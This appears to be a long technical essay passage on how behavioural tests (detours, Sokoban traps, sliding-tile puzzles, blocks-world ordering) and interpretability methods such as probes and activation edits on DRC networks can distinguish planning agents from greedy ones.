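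Bug2, the wall-follower, goes right at (2,3) and turns only after touching the wall, whereas a planner that sees the layout can go up immediately. The first move therefore distinguishes them if the agent starts at least one square back from the wall. If it started inside the pocket, at (3,3), both would step left.

Route lengths also provide evidence. Lumelsky and Stepanov prove that for any strategy that lacks a complete view of the scene, some layout forces a path almost as long as the straight-line distance from start to target plus the perimeters of the obstacles near the target. An agent that consistently takes the shortest route through a wide variety of unfamiliar layouts is therefore unlikely to be navigating without a complete view.

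Wall-following also requires some memory. Bug2 has to remember how far it was from the target when it hit the wall. It also goes right on its first visit to (2,3) but up on its second, which a network without memory can't do if it sees the same picture both times. Wall-following is therefore a weaker objection for the maze network than for agents that keep a record of past observations, like the one Bush trained on Craftax.

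But an agent can turn early without planning. *The Bug2 strategy* (LaValle, 2020) also illustrates VisBug, a variant with a range sensor. VisBug chooses among the directions in which the measured depth jumps, where an obstacle's edge is likely to be, so it can turn before touching anything. To detect a rule like this, the experimenter can add a bend to the dead end so that its closed end isn't visible from the choice point.

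A late turn is evidence against search only if the agent could have seen the wall earlier. Madani and colleagues, for example, built a planner that senses only the squares next to it. It plans a route on its remembered map, walks into any barrier that has appeared since, and plans again.

### Changing the map together with the goal

An agent with stored path lengths for many targets still passes the detour test. To detect such an agent, the experimenter has to change the walls and the goal at the same time.

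Suppose the edit makes (5,3) the target and a new wall at (3,1) blocks the bottom route. By the old distances, up and down still look equally good from (2,3). An agent that goes down reaches (2,1), where the old distance is 5. The next square on its route is now a wall and both open neighbours have a distance of 6, so it stalls. A planner that sees the new wall takes the upper route and arrives in seven steps.

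An agent still using distances from the old map would pass by luck if it happened to turn upward. To prevent this, the experimenter should first run the goal edit on the old map, see which way the agent goes, and then block that side.

| Agent starting at (2,3), with the new wall at (3,1) | First move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy on straight-line distance | Right | Stalls in the pocket at (3,3) |
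| Bug2, turning left at obstacles | Right | Arrives in nine steps |
| Greedy on the old stored distances, turning down | Down | Stalls at (2,1) |
| Greedy on a signal spreading from the target | Up | Arrives in seven steps |
| Planner that sees the walls | Up | Arrives in seven steps |

A spreading signal still passes the test because it travels only through squares that are open now. It gets as far as (4,1) along the bottom and stops. The signal that comes over the top gives (2,4) a value of 6 and (2,2) a value of 8, so the agent goes up, as a planner would.

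The test also depends on the agent seeing the new wall. One strategy in the study by Madani and colleagues stores yesterday's route as a list of moves, one for each location. With fixed barriers and no errors in movement, it took 39 steps on average, and the planner took 18. When a tenth of the barriers changed each day and 2% of moves went astray, the stored route took 209 steps and the planner took 80. These are increases to about 5.4 and 4.4 times the original averages. The planner also needed many more steps because its map was outdated.

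Each stray move also made the planner's map less useful, because the planner tracked its position by counting its own steps. The greedy agent did not have this problem because it could smell which moves led toward the food. With enough stray moves, the greedy mixture did better than the planner. An agent that plans can therefore still do badly on a detour if it is wrong about where it is.

### Jumping spiders

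Biologists have run a very similar test on *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and often take roundabout routes to reach them. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, put each spider on a platform 25 centimetres high, from which it could see a dead-spider lure in one of two dishes. A raised walkway led to each dish. To get onto a walkway, the spider had to climb down from the platform and go to the pole at the walkway's far end. It couldn't see the lure again until it had covered most of the route.

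Tarsitano and Jackson counted the first pole the spider touched as its choice. They used 12 arrangements, including mirror images, and decided at random which dish held the lure. In some arrangements the spider had to set off in a direction more than 90 degrees away from the lure, and in some it had to walk past the wrong pole to reach the right one. The lure's position significantly influenced the spiders' choice in five of the six pairs of arrangements. In the sixth pair, few spiders chose either pole when the lure was in one of the dishes.

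These results apply only to spiders that made a choice, and many did not. Between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., only five of 64 spiders touched a pole, and the main analysis excludes those hours. The proportion of spiders that made a choice varied between arrangements, but there was no evidence that the proportion of correct choices varied.

Wall-following can't explain the choice, because the spiders made it before touching either route. Tarsitano and Jackson discuss an earlier suggestion that jumping spiders head for objects that will bring them closer to their prey, which would be a greedy rule with intermediate goals. This rule doesn't fit the arrangements in which the correct pole lay in the opposite direction from the lure. Spiders that had taken the wrong route were also more likely to give up, even while the lure was out of sight. They gave up most often at the top of the first pole. The spiders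 evidently remembered something about where the lure was or how the route should run.

In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) found that all 15 species they tested chose the correct walkway more often than the incorrect one, again with the prey out of sight after the start. They interpret this as "genuine cognition based on representation". But a spider that picks a pole while still on the platform only needs to remember which one it picked, and it is harder to explain how it made that choice.

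Tarsitano and Andrew (1999), in *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, studied the spiders' eye movements. Before setting off, a *Portia* turns on the spot and fixes its main eyes on one object after another. In some tests both routes led to the lure. In others one route had a gap, and the spiders chose the complete route after inspecting both.

A simple rule for moving the eyes could produce that choice. Suppose the spider looks along the walkway away from the lure, turns its gaze back toward the lure wherever the walkway breaks off, and then walks to whatever it has looked at most. It would look longest at the complete route without imagining itself walking along either one. By following the rule, the spider still works out which pole is connected to the lure when it needs to decide, so the rule has much in common with a signal spreading from the target. The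 rule would also work if the map changed, since the spider reads the connections from the scene in front of it.

### Sliding tiles

A detour can also be a sequence of moves in a puzzle. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one blank on a 3×3 board, and a tile next to the blank can slide into it. The usual measure of distance adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its proper place. Suppose the top row reads 2, 5, 3, the middle row 4, 1, 6, and the bottom row 7, 8, blank, and the goal is to have the tiles in order with the blank last. The distance is 4. Only the 6 and the 8 can move, and both are already in place, so either move raises the distance to 5. This position is a local minimum, and every solution must start by moving away from the goal.

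In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four language models 50 random puzzles of varying difficulty, without letting them run code. When the models had to write a whole solution in one attempt, GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% with a prompt that demonstrated a search guided by tile distances. Many of the other attempts failed because they included illegal moves.

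To separate planning from keeping track of the board, Schepanowski and Ling then had a program show the model the current board, the legal moves and the previous move at each turn. The model chose a move and the program updated the board, for up to 50 moves. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in 100% of its runs, Gemini-2.5-Pro in 92% and Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct in 86%. GPT-5-mini mostly avoided repeats but used all 50 moves in 68% of its runs. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

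A greedy agent could produce loops like these, because if it can't stay put, it goes back and forth at a local minimum. On average, GPT-5-mini made nearly 47 legal moves and ended up only about six steps closer to the goal. Every move changes the distance by exactly one, so about 26 of its moves must have lowered the distance and about 20 raised it. These totals are consistent with greedy looping, but a mostly random walk with a slight pull toward the goal would give the same ones.

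The loops also suggest that the models failed to follow instructions, which is a separate problem from greed. The models had instructions not to undo the previous move. Without undoing a move, returning to an earlier board takes at least 12 moves, with the blank going three times around a block of four squares, so any shorter loop breaks the instruction. Schepanowski and Ling report that all the models frequently ignored the ban on repeating moves. A greedy model that followed its instructions would have made a different legal move, since one is always available.

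The procedure may have caused some of the failures. The prompt called for the move that makes "the most progress toward the goal", which is close to a definition of greedy goal-following, and it allowed only a single number as the answer. The input included none of the earlier boards, so a model couldn't carry a good plan over to the next turn, and moves from two reasonable plans made on successive turns could undo each other. Repeating a board also counts as a loop, even on a successful route, so the Bug2 agent in the cup would count as looping because it passes (2,3) twice on its way to the target.

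GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles at first, but none after receiving what should have been help. The 0% result is therefore poor evidence about what the model can plan. It shows that the model didn't plan effectively under this procedure, but not whether the cause was greedy choices, missing memory or disregard of the instructions.

Measuring single moves would be more informative. The puzzle has only 181,440 solvable boards, so a program can compute the length of the shortest solution from each one. An experimenter could then select boards on which one legal move lowers the tile distance but lengthens the shortest solution, while another raises the tile distance but shortens the solution. A model that is greedy about tile distance should choose the first move, and one that plans well should choose the second. Boards on which the two measures agree would serve the same purpose as the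 layout without a wall. The experimenter could also compare the effect of editing the model's activations with the effect of actually changing the goal arrangement in the prompt.

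## Traps and tasks with several dependent steps

A greedy agent that acts partly at random can eventually wander out of a dead end, but it can't recover from a trap, where one wrong step makes the target permanently unreachable.

### A box that can't be pulled back

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. *Solving Sokoban with forward-backward reinforcement learning* (2021) calls the game "riddled with irreversible moves". In sliding-tile puzzles, by contrast, the player can always undo a move by sliding the tile back, as *PACE* (2026) points out.

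A 4×4 grid has a box at (2,2), its target at (3,1), a wall at (1,1) and the agent at (2,3), directly above the box. (Squares are again named by column, then row.) The box is two squares from its target, and pushing it down or right brings it one square nearer.

Pushing the box down takes one move and reduces its distance to the target to 1, but the box is then at (2,1) and can never move again. To push it right, the agent would have to stand at (1,1), which is a wall. That wall also stops the box from moving left. The agent can't push it up either, because there is nowhere to stand below the bottom row.

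The solution takes six moves. The agent walks left and down to (1,2), pushes the box right to (3,2), walks up and right to (3,3), and pushes the box down onto the target. An agent that judges each step by the box's distance to the target won't find this solution, because the first two moves leave the distance at 2 while pushing down reduces it immediately.

Without the wall at (1,1), the quickest solution takes four moves and starts with a push down. Removing that wall gives the matched layout, in which an agent that responds to the wall should push down first instead of walking left.

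A slightly different greedy agent might rank pushes and ignore the walking between them. It would rank down and right equally, so it might pass by luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner gets each such choice right 90% of the time and this agent 50% of the time. A success at one trap then favours planning by only 1.8 to 1. In a puzzle with five such traps, the planner succeeds 59% of the time and the greedy agent 3%, a ratio of about 19 to 1. Because the planner also fails 41% of the time, a single failure in such a puzzle is weak evidence that an agent is greedy.

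### An agent that draws the future

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a model that proposes a move, generates a picture of the board after that move, and continues from the picture. One version imagines a single plan. Another, called branching, also tries alternative moves along the way and rejects the bad ones. A third imagines two complete plans and chooses between them. An action-only version, built from the same starting model, outputs moves without pictures. Because the researchers know which versions they trained to compare futures, the results also help check how well traps can detect such a comparison.

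All these versions trained on ordinary Sokoban puzzles with two boxes. The researchers then gave them two sets of trap puzzles. "Deadlock" puzzles contain legal pushes that make the puzzle unsolvable, though the harm shows only later. "Structural Fork" puzzles offer several legal choices, some of which lead to dead ends. Each system saw only the opening position and had to produce the whole solution. The table gives the percentage solved out of 100 puzzles in each column.

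| System | 2 boxes, Deadlock | 2 boxes, Fork | 3 boxes, Deadlock | 3 boxes, Fork | 4 boxes, Deadlock | 4 boxes, Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 84 | 42 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 60 | 23 | 20 | 17 | 12 |
| Action-only version | 12 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agima, single plan | 22 | 87 | 39 | 34 | 27 | 22 |
| Agima, branching | 30 | 84 | 39 | 39 | 32 | 32 |
| Agima, two plans | 60 | 93 | 48 | 46 | 24 | 22 |

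Two other action-only models, from the Qwen family, solved at most 6% of the Deadlock puzzles and 19% of the forks.

The two-box Deadlock puzzles give the clearest evidence that comparing plans helps. According to the researchers, scores on ordinary two-box puzzles were close to the maximum after training. Yet the single-plan version solved only 22% of the Deadlock puzzles, while the two-plan version, trained on the same underlying puzzles, solved 60%.

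However, the single-plan version learned only from expert solutions, which never contain a fatal push, while the two-plan version also learned from failures. In 21% of its two-plan examples, at least one plan ended in a deadlock, which a search program had labelled. The two-plan version may have learned to recognise bad positions, and that alone would keep it out of some traps. The branching version relies on recognition even more, because each alternative it tries is a single imagined move. It has to reject a push based on the next board, without looking further ahead.

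The four-box scores are weak evidence about the effect of traps. The single-plan version solved 27% of the Deadlock puzzles and 22% of the forks, but only 19% of ordinary four-box puzzles under the same conditions. Keeping track of four boxes through a whole solution seems to be hard even without special traps. The action-only version solved none of the ordinary four-box puzzles, so its near-zero scores on the trap puzzles don't show that the traps caused its failures. With only 100 puzzles per set, differences of about five points could also be due to chance.

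In the Pacman test, the agent must collect all the food while a ghost chases it. The researchers built layouts where going for the nearer food first leaves no way to finish, but a route that starts with the farther food succeeds. In one example, the nearer food looks safe because the ghost is far away, but when Pacman turns back for the rest, the ghost has cut off its escape. On 8×8 grids with two to eight pieces of food, the single-plan version succeeded 7% to 22% of the time and the two-plan version 37% to 54%. On 10×10 grids, the single-plan version succeeded 5% of the time and the two-plan version 12%.

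GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6% to 19% on the smaller grids and 0% on the larger ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never exceeded 1%. On ordinary Pacman layouts, both scored 0% even when they saw the real board after every move. They therefore had a more basic problem, and their low scores on the grids don't show that they greedily chase the nearest food.

In the Pacman layouts, the farther food is always the right one to start with, so an agent that learned to go to the farther food first could also pass without any lookahead. Agima could not have learned this rule from the trap layouts, which were not in its training, but a fair test for other agents should include layouts where the nearer food is the right choice.

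Agima's imagined pictures clearly affect its moves. On ordinary four-box puzzles, with a real picture every five moves, the single-plan version solved 40%. Replacing its imagined pictures with grey ones cut this to 1%, and replacing them with the last real picture cut it to 0%. Some of the drop may come from the strangeness of the input. In a maze task, Agima did worse with grey pictures (8% success) than the action-only version did with none (23%).

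The researchers then trained the models further on ordinary three-box puzzles, rewarding them only for solving the puzzle. Across the three- and four-box trap sets, success rose from 30.3% to 41.0% for the version trained to compare plans and from 30.0% to 50.3% for the branching version. The action-only version improved on its training puzzles but stayed near zero on the traps.

The model trained to compare plans also changed its method, and now wrote a second plan only after predicting that the first would fail. When the researchers executed the rejected plans, in every set at least 95.5% of them failed. But the model missed many other bad plans. It wrote a second plan in about 31% of puzzles and failed in 59%, so in at least 28% it failed without writing a second plan.

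### The Sussman anomaly

An agent can also fail a task by doing the right things in the wrong order. The standard example comes from the blocks world, where a robot stacks blocks on a table. The robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. Block C sits on A, with B beside them. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

This problem became famous through HACKER, the problem-solving program in Gerald Sussman's thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973). It is called the Sussman anomaly, although Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit the problem to Allen Brown.

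Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, describes how STRIPS, an early planning program, takes two subgoals one at a time. To get A on B, it moves C off A to the table and puts A on B. To get B on C, it then has to take A off B, put B on C and put A back, for a total of five moves. Starting with B on C takes seven moves, because it buries A under both other blocks. The best plan takes three moves, putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. This plan starts work on one subgoal, completes the other, and then returns to the first.

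A greedy agent that counts unmet subgoals gets stuck here. The count starts at 2, and putting B on C lowers it to 1. The only legal move after that is to take B off again, which raises the count.

But a greedy agent with a better count succeeds. Suppose it counts the blocks that are out of place, where a block is in place only if every block beneath it is too. All three blocks start out of place. Moving C to the table is the only move that lowers the count, because B would still be out of place on top of a misplaced C. The agent then moves B onto C and A onto B, completing the shortest plan without looking ahead. Gupta and Nau describe essentially this rule as "hill-climbing". They prove that it finds a shortest plan for any problem of this type in which no blocks obstruct each other's final moves. Solving the Sussman anomaly therefore rules out working through the subgoals separately, but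 it doesn't show that an agent searches.

Problems are harder when blocks get in each other's way. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and A and D must swap places. Neither can move straight to its goal because the other is there, so one has to go on the table first. In larger problems, moving one well-chosen block to the table can free several others. Gupta and Nau show that finding the shortest plan is then NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. Their greedy rule still finds a plan at most twice as long as the shortest. A blocks-world test for search should therefore use problems like these and score the length of the plan, not just whether the agent finishes.

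Even then, the robot can always unstack blocks it has misplaced. Tate notes that STRIPS recovers from the anomaly only because it can achieve the lost subgoal again. He contrasts this with a problem about keys and boxes, in which similar interference would stop such a planner from finding any solution.

### Keys, doors and a language model

Besides trying to redirect GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues tested how well it navigates without any edits. They used grids from 7×7 to 15×15 with varying wall densities and measured the share of moves that lay on a shortest route. That share fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. It was 100% in open grids and 66.6% in mazes with no loops. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid made no significant difference, nor did swapping the start and the goal.

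A greedy agent would also score 100% on open grids and do worse as walls were added, but so would a planner that makes more mistakes on harder problems. Telling them apart would require measuring the model's accuracy only on squares where the greedy move and the best move differ.

In 100 runs where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The prompt had already told it to go to the key first, then to the door, then to the goal, so it didn't have to work out the order of these dependent steps itself.

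With the door removed, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. That 75% should be compared with about half, the share expected from aimless errors, because every step on a grid goes either toward the key or away from it. The expected share is higher if the key and the goal are on opposite sides of the agent. The 17% is easier to interpret, since the prompt asked for the fewest steps possible.

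In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A model with no preference would do so about half the time, but this model might have taken that route more often even without the key. Arghal and colleagues ran the same grids without the key but don't report how often the model took that route, which would be the natural comparison. They report slightly lower success with the key than without it, 71.4% against 75.5%, a gap small enough to be chance.

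They suggest that the key attracts the model because keys usually mean progress in games. Taking a useless key shows that a familiar object can influence the route even when it doesn't help with the task. It doesn't by itself show that an agent is greedy, because an agent that searches could do the same if it gave some value to having a key.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for maps and plans in the model's activations. Before the model began reasoning, a probe could identify the contents of about 70% of squares. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was much less reliable about walls. After the reasoning, probe accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. A rough map with few walls is about what a simple greedy agent would need. However, the probes used only a few tokens at the end of the prompt or of the reasoning, and the model could still use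 the full grid in the text.

Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. After reasoning, the best one got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before. The best result for getting the first five moves all correct was 7.3%, from before reasoning. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but a probe could score about 7% without detecting a plan if the agent often keeps going in the same direction. Suppose, with an invented figure, that it does so on 65% of its moves. A probe that decodes only the first move, correctly 41.5% of the time, and predicts that it repeats would get all five right about 7.4% of the time. A better baseline than random guessing would be a probe that uses only the direction of the goal and how often routes go straight.

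### How a greedy agent could pass

The box example tests only the simplest greedy rule. An agent could also refuse any push that leaves a box in a corner away from its target. In the 4×4 grid, this rules out pushing down first, so the agent pushes right, then down, and solves the puzzle without considering what happens after the next push.

Agents can learn such checks. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes an agent that writes itself a playbook from experience. Its Sokoban playbook includes a warning never to trap blocks between walls or other blocks, and a greedy rule to go first for the nearest goal or the box closest to one. Avoiding traps isn't evidence against search either, because search programs use the same knowledge to save work. *AI in Game Playing* (2018) lists tables of known deadlocks among the standard tools of Sokoban solvers. *Solving Multi-Agent Sokoban via LaCAM* (2026)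 predicts that adding more known dead-end patterns would improve its planner.

Dependent steps have a similar shortcut. A short list of rules handles a key and a door:

1. If the way to the goal is open, step toward the goal.
2. If you have the key, step toward the door.
3. Otherwise, step toward the key.

The agent goes down the list and follows the first rule that applies. Fetching the key makes the second rule apply, and opening the door makes the first one apply. Each step is greedy, and the agent takes the steps in the right order without representing that order anywhere. Roboticists have built similar systems. *Teleo-Reactive Programs and the Triple-Tower Architecture* (Nilsson, 2001) describes a robot that keeps an up-to-date description of its situation and uses it to trigger its actions.

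An agent like this would also pass some goal-injection tests. If an edit moved the goal behind a different locked door, the same rules would send the agent to the key and then to the new door.

### Decoys, new combinations and distant walls

A decoy key can expose some of these rule chains. An agent whose rule is "go to any key you see" will take a useless key every time. GPT-OSS-20B left the decoy alone in 83% of runs, so that rule doesn't describe it well. An agent following a chain that starts from the blocked door, like the one above, ignores the decoy when there is no door. The experimenter can expose that chain by including two keys, only one of which fits the door. The test also needs a version with a neutral object in the decoy's place, to show how often the agent passes that square anyway.

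Fixed rules have more trouble with familiar parts in a new combination. Suppose each key works only once and the agent is carrying one. The target lies behind two doors in a row, and a side room, locked by a third door, contains two more keys. If the agent uses its key on the first door to the target, it seems to make progress but has no key for the second. It needs to open the side room first to get the two keys for those doors.

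An agent might pass the test by always collecting every key first. In a matched layout, the side room is empty and there is only one door before the target, so an agent that uses its key on the side room can't reach the target. The best first move therefore depends on how many doors and keys lie farther along each route. An agent could follow a rule based on those counts, but each new combination needs a new rule, which an agent can't have learned if it has never met that combination.

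In box-pushing tasks, the experimenter can place the clue that a move is a mistake away from where the agent makes it. Take a grid with five columns and four rows, with the box at (2,2), the agent at (2,3), the target at (5,1) and a wall at (4,1). Pushing the box down reduces its distance to the target from 4 to 3 and leaves it at (2,1), with open squares on both sides. But the box can no longer reach the target, because the agent can't get below it to push it up and the wall blocks the box's way along the bottom row. The solution is to push the box right three times along the second row and then down. Without the wall, pushing down first would be the quickest solution. In a longer row, the wall could be even farther from the box.

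The table compares several agents on the two grids. Each agent chooses among pushes. If two look equally good, it takes the one it can start sooner.

| Agent | 4×4 grid, wall next to the landing square | Five-column grid, wall farther away | Five-column grid without the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy on the box's straight-line distance | Loses the box | Loses the box | Solves it |
| The same, but avoids corners away from the target | Solves it | Loses the box | Solves it |
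| Follows a signal spreading from the target through the squares a box can come from | Solves it | Solves it | Solves it |
| Planner | Solves it | Solves it | Solves it |

As with detours, a spreading signal works as well as a plan. It starts at the target and works backward through the possible pushes. It never reaches the bottom row to the left of the wall, which keeps the agent from pushing the box there. This gets much harder with several boxes. Whether one box is stuck can depend on where the others are, so the signal has to spread through arrangements of all the boxes and the agent. An open 5×5 board has 6,900 such arrangements with two boxes and 265,650 with four. Traps in which one box blocks another are therefore the most demanding of these tests.

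A computer can find such traps automatically. When generating puzzles, *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) first discards obvious failures, such as boxes in corners, and then runs an exhaustive search to check that each remaining puzzle has a solution. An experimenter could use the same two steps to find pushes that pass the simple check but make the puzzle unsolvable. A network might still learn larger patterns that cover many of these traps, so the test set should include types of trap that the network did not see in training.

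Combining a trap with a goal edit would make the test more demanding, but neither the Agima tests nor the key-and-door tests did this. Suppose the target in the 4×4 grid is really at (2,1), so pushing the box down solves the puzzle in one move. If an edit shifts the target to (3,1), the same push leaves the box stuck in a corner away from the new target. An agent can't tell whether that corner is safe without using the new target. An edit might change where the agent tries to send the box but leave its old information about which corners are safe. Even an agent that searches could then make the bad push, because the rest of the network would still treat a box in that corner as being on the target.

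## Looking inside: can the network be seen to compare routes?

A planner and an agent that follows a signal spreading from the target pass the same detour and trap tests. Behaviour alone can't show whether a successful agent considered a second route. To find out, researchers have to look at what the network computes before the agent moves.

### What internal evidence has to show

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that an agent plans. It must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate these plans by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. To show this in a maze or a box puzzle, researchers would need to find candidate routes in the activations before the agent acts, see the network change routes that fail, and show that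 rewriting a route inside the network changes the agent's behaviour.

A route that never changes could be a stored habit, and one that a probe can read but that doesn't affect behaviour could be a by-product of some other calculation.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists similar signs of planning. It also lists plans that grow from both the boxes and the targets, and several partial plans that grow at once. Those two signs describe one particular search method. An agent could also search by working forward from its own position, one route at a time, and it would show neither sign.

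### The Sokoban network

The most detailed evidence comes from a type of network called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), playing Sokoban. Guez and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and trained it by reinforcement learning. They gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure, yet it rivalled systems built to plan. It also did better with extra time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.7% improvement in its solve rate when it sees the opening position ten times before it moves.

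The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. In each of three layers, every square has its own set of 32 numbers, which the network updates mainly from the squares around it. Before each move, the network runs through the three layers three times, in passes called ticks. The memory carries over to the next move, so the DRC, unlike the maze network, can start working out a route before one move and finish it before a later one.

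Memory seems to reduce the number of layers a network needs for Sokoban. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), networks that carried information between moves did best with two to four layers, while networks without memory kept improving with more layers. The best network with memory had four layers and outscored the best one without memory, which had eight.

### Reading a route before the agent takes it

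Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on 8×8 boards with four boxes. They then trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers for its own square in one layer.

These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, whereas in the Craftax agent the two kinds did about equally well. Giving the probes neighbouring squares as well barely helped, so the network evidently stores each part of a route at the square it concerns. When the probes' answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. The network also distinguishes squares it will use from squares it won't, whereas a distance field would give a direction at every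 square.

The raw board is a weak baseline because a linear probe applied to one square of it can't work out a route. The comparison shows that the network has computed where the boxes will go, but not how it computed this.

To watch plans develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps in 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plan decoded by the probes came to match the agent's later behavior more closely. This shows that the plan settled, but not necessarily that it got better. Such a gradual change would make sense if the agent followed a spreading signal, but there is no obvious reason for it if the agent only looked up stored values.

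The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists of individual examples, which Bush and colleagues call qualitative. In one, the decoded plan first takes a box along an appealing route that turns out to be blocked, then changes to a longer one. In another, the network changes which target it plans to push a box to. In others, the plan adapts when walls appear or disappear during a game.

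An agent's future position can be predictable from its activations even if it doesn't compare routes. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory to find food and water and avoid predators in a 96×96 world called ForageWorld. From an agent's activations, they could predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance, which they take as a sign of long-range planning. But an agent's position would also be partly predictable if it knew where it was and had regular habits. The predictions also fell to chance unless training included an extra task in which the agent reported its own position. Without evidence that the agent revises these predictions, or that changing them changes its route, they don't show that it compares routes.

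### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the decoded routes affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the routes led the agent to the area with the boxes, and in the other they led a box to its target. For each set, they made 25 designs by hand, then rotated and reflected them to produce 200 levels. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

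The researchers made the edits with the vectors that the probes had learned. At squares on the short route, they added the vector for "never", and at the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction the agent or box should take. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers made the same edits with vectors from untrained, random probes. The table gives the percentage of successes.

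| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edit supplies only the start of the long route, and the network fills in the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changes to the long route, which suggests that the edit works by changing the plan.

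Success rates varied widely between random probes. For the agent's route in layer 3, five random probes averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one of them succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. With only two routes available, almost anything that steers the agent away from one will make it more likely to take the other. The box edits in layer 3 are more convincing, because random probes rarely succeeded at those and their results varied little.

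Marking squares "never" is also rather like building a wall across them. If a spreading signal could no longer cross those squares, an agent following it would take the long way too. The edits therefore show that the stored route guides the agent, but they don't show that the network compared that route with another.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of how a DRC constructs its routes. They studied a separately trained network and found they didn't need probes, because individual channels already hold the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will get pushed right. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which hold the movements of boxes, the agent or both.

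To test this, they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute their values from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

Some path channels hold pushes due within about ten steps, and others hold pushes as many as 50 steps away. This matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, because a map with one direction per square couldn't represent both pushes. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, then moves to a short-term channel.

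The network builds routes with kernels, small tables of weights that it applies at every square. Suppose a box is at the left end of a corridor and its target is at the right end. The network first activates "box right" near the box and near the target. One kind of kernel then extends a chain of these activations forward from the box, one square at a time, while another extends a chain backward from the target. If the gap is 14 squares, each chain covers only seven before they meet, so the route takes about half as many updates as building it from one end. Other kernels let a chain turn a corner, but they are weaker, so chains tend to go straight until something blocks them.

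Walls produce negative values, which stop a chain. The same kernels can also carry those negative values back along it. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this on a 20×20 board:

1. A chain growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could go straight on or turn.
2. It went straight on, met a wall, turned and ran into another wall.
3. Negative values spread back from that wall and weakened the chain as far as the junction.
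4. The other branch grew from the junction and joined the chain coming from the box.

This is backtracking, which means giving up a partial route that has failed and returning to an earlier choice. To check the cause, the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive. The chain then stayed in place, and the finished plan went straight through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They say the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels have other functions, such as choosing between routes.

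That choice happens because short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square. One level had two equally good routes, down then right and right then down. Both were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had shut off the other. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the competing channels, both routes stayed active.

Knowing the mechanism also helped them fix a failure. Chains fade as they get longer, and the network, trained on 10×10 boards, couldn't solve one zigzag layout on boards larger than 15×15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the chains by 1.2 let it solve the layout on boards up to 25×25.

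### Is this only another local rule?

The network applies the same weights at every square, and a chain grows because of what is next to it, much as in the wavefront algorithm. No part of the mechanism examines the whole board and selects a route. Taufeeque and colleagues themselves compare the values in path channels to a value function, because positive values spread from targets, negative values spread from obstacles, and the network selects the strongest direction. By that description, the DRC might be just another greedy agent following a field that it recomputes for each board.

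Another of their experiments supports this objection. They started the network with two partly built routes for one box, 13 and seven squares long, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When a third square was missing from the longer route, it chose the shorter one. The choice depended on how soon and how strongly each route connected, not on how many pushes it required. In normal play, short routes usually win because they connect sooner. The network therefore doesn't seem to count and compare the steps in each route, even though it lost reward for each step in training.

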